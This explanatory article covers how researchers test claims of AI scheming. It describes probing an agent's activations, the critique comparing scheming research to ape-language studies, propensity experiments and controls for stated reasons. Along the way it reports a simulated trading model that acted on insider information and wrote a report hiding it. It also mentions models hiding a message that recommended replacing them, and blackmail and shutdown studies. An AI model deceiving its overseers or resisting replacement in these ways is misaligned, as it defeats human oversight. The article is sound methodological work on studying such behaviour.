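An agent may make a wrong move because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it has the goal's location wrong. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt. This probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its predictions were imprecise for walls, but its most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

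The researchers then checked whether each move would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the map, which suggests that many errors came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

 

But some wrong moves would fit an imprecise map by chance, and the agent's moves matched the real grid slightly more often than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%). A fair test would compare the 57.9% with the share of wrong moves expected to fit by chance.

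A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues checked this by replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers always did. The reconstructed map is therefore evidence of what the model has represented, but nobody has yet shown that this particular information drives its choices.

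### The lesson from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research on AI scheming has neglected such controls. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. He might have learned only that if he kept signing, he would get food.

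Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in claims about scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might just have been bad moves.
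- **Unclear theory.** A model that receives two conflicting instructions may waver between them. If one of them is to shut down, this looks like resistance, but the same wavering over which dessert to recommend would alarm nobody.
- **Mentalistic language.** Papers describe models as "willing" or "pretending" when the results would fit a simpler description.

Defenders of this research accept much of the criticism but reply that the need for controls depends on the claim. If a developer says that its model never blackmails anyone, one case is enough to refute it, but a claim about how readily a model blackmails people needs a control condition. Defenders also say that the blackmail study openly presented its contrived scenario as a stress test. They argue that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs, and that if a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, it makes sense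 to describe the character in those terms.

For someone reading a log, the dispute about language matters less than it seems. A description such as "The agent expected the smaller file to go through" is harmless if it leads to a prediction that a rerun could refute.

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues responded to the call for controls by placing 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended replacing it. They varied 12 factors independently over more than 600,000 samples. Six should matter to a strategic agent, including whether the action would work and whether humans would review it. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, have no connection to strategy.

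The strategic and non-strategic factors explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and the strategic factors did not become more or less important in more capable models. Stated goals and conflicts between the model's goal and its users' had some of the largest effects. Whether the action would work was not among the factors with the largest effects, although it comes closest to the definition of strategy used here. The researchers acknowledge that the split between the two groups is partly a judgement call, and the non-strategic group includes instructions to avoid misbehaviour, which a strategic agent might well follow.

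Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that the way researchers choose a scenario to rerun can bias the comparison. If a researcher adjusts a scenario that threatens the model until it misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour, the drop may only mean that the first result was unusually high. The team reduced this problem by adjusting their scenarios on random combinations of factors.

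### One line from a trading log

In a simulated investment firm, a model received an insider tip and an email in which its manager demanded better results. It traded on the tip. Before reporting to the manager, it wrote "I can't admit to acting on insider information" (quoted by Summerfield and colleagues) and planned a report that would not raise suspicion.

The line is striking, and the report that followed was consistent with it. By the standard of the ape-language critique, this establishes that the model can produce this combination of reasoning and action, which is all the original researchers claimed. We would need the number of runs to say how often it happens. We would also need a run in which hiding the trade had no effect on the manager before we could say that the model hid it to produce that effect.

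One such control would add a message saying that the manager already knows about the tip. An agent that conceals the trade to avoid suspicion should then mention it more often, while an agent imitating guilty traders in fiction might write the same evasive report. A second control could replace the tip with a legal one, to test whether the agent usually leaves its sources out of its reports.

### When a stated reason counts as evidence

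The trading agent's reasoning matched its action, but the two often differ. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint frequently changed the answer, yet the models mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. A model's failure to mention a reason is therefore poor evidence that the reason played no part. It is not evidence of deceit either, because nobody knows how often we should expect a model to mention such an influence.

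*SchemeArena* (2026) switched different pressures on and off for five agents and found that pressure often led an agent to write about scheming without doing it. Some agents also schemed without writing about it. *Thought Branches* (2025) repeatedly resamples individual sentences of a model's reasoning to measure how resilient they are, which a reader can't judge from a single transcript.

A stated reason deserves more weight if it predicts what the agent does when conditions change. "The image is too large, so I will shrink it" implies that the agent would leave a small image alone. If it shrinks small images too, the sentence was a poor guide to its behaviour, however sensible it sounded. Leaving them alone is evidence for the stated reason, because the prediction could have failed.

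### A small experiment on the shop agent

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the shop agent shrinks rejected images because it expects this to work. The researcher collects 40 logs in which the shop rejected an oversized image, choosing them by the error and not by what the agent did next. A smaller picture of the same product is available in every case. The researcher restores each log to the moment after the error and continues it once in each of three conditions, for 120 runs in total. In each run, the researcher records whether the agent resizes the rejected image within its next five actions.

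| Condition | Sentence added to the error | Strategy predicts | Habit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | About 80% resize | About 80% |
| Irrelevant rule | "File names must be in lower case." (They already are.) | About 80% | About 80% |
| Resizing useless | "Only original, unedited files are accepted." | About 10% | About 80% |

The irrelevant rule is the main control condition, because any extra sentence might distract the agent. The unchanged runs show whether it did. The researcher writes down the decision rule before starting:

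gap = share that resize with the irrelevant rule − share that resize when resizing is useless

- If the gap is at least 40 points, the expected effect guided the action.
- If it is below 20 points, the result favours habit.
- Anything in between is undecided, as is any result where fewer than half the agents resize under the irrelevant rule.

If 34 of 40 agents resize with the irrelevant rule and 5 of 40 when resizing is useless, the gap is 72.5 percentage points, which favours strategy. If the numbers are 34 and 30, the gap is 10 points, which favours habit. Before concluding that it is habit, the researcher should ask the model in a separate prompt whether the shop would take a resized file, because an agent that misunderstood the rule may have resized the file in the mistaken expectation that the shop would take it.

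With too few runs, a large gap between conditions can arise by chance. An agent that resizes 80% of the time whatever the rule would produce a gap of 40 percentage points in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments of this size, but in about one in nine experiments with five runs per condition.

The same runs also test whether the agent's stated reasons match its actions. If it writes that edited files are not allowed and then picks the smaller picture, its stated reason and its action have changed together. If it writes this but resizes the image anyway, its explanations in the original logs also deserve less trust.

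A large gap could still come from two memorised responses, one for oversized files and one for shops that want originals. The researcher can make this less likely by repeating the experiment with a rule the model has probably never encountered. For example, the shop could reject any picture edited on a Friday, and the researcher could run the agent on a Friday and on a Saturday.
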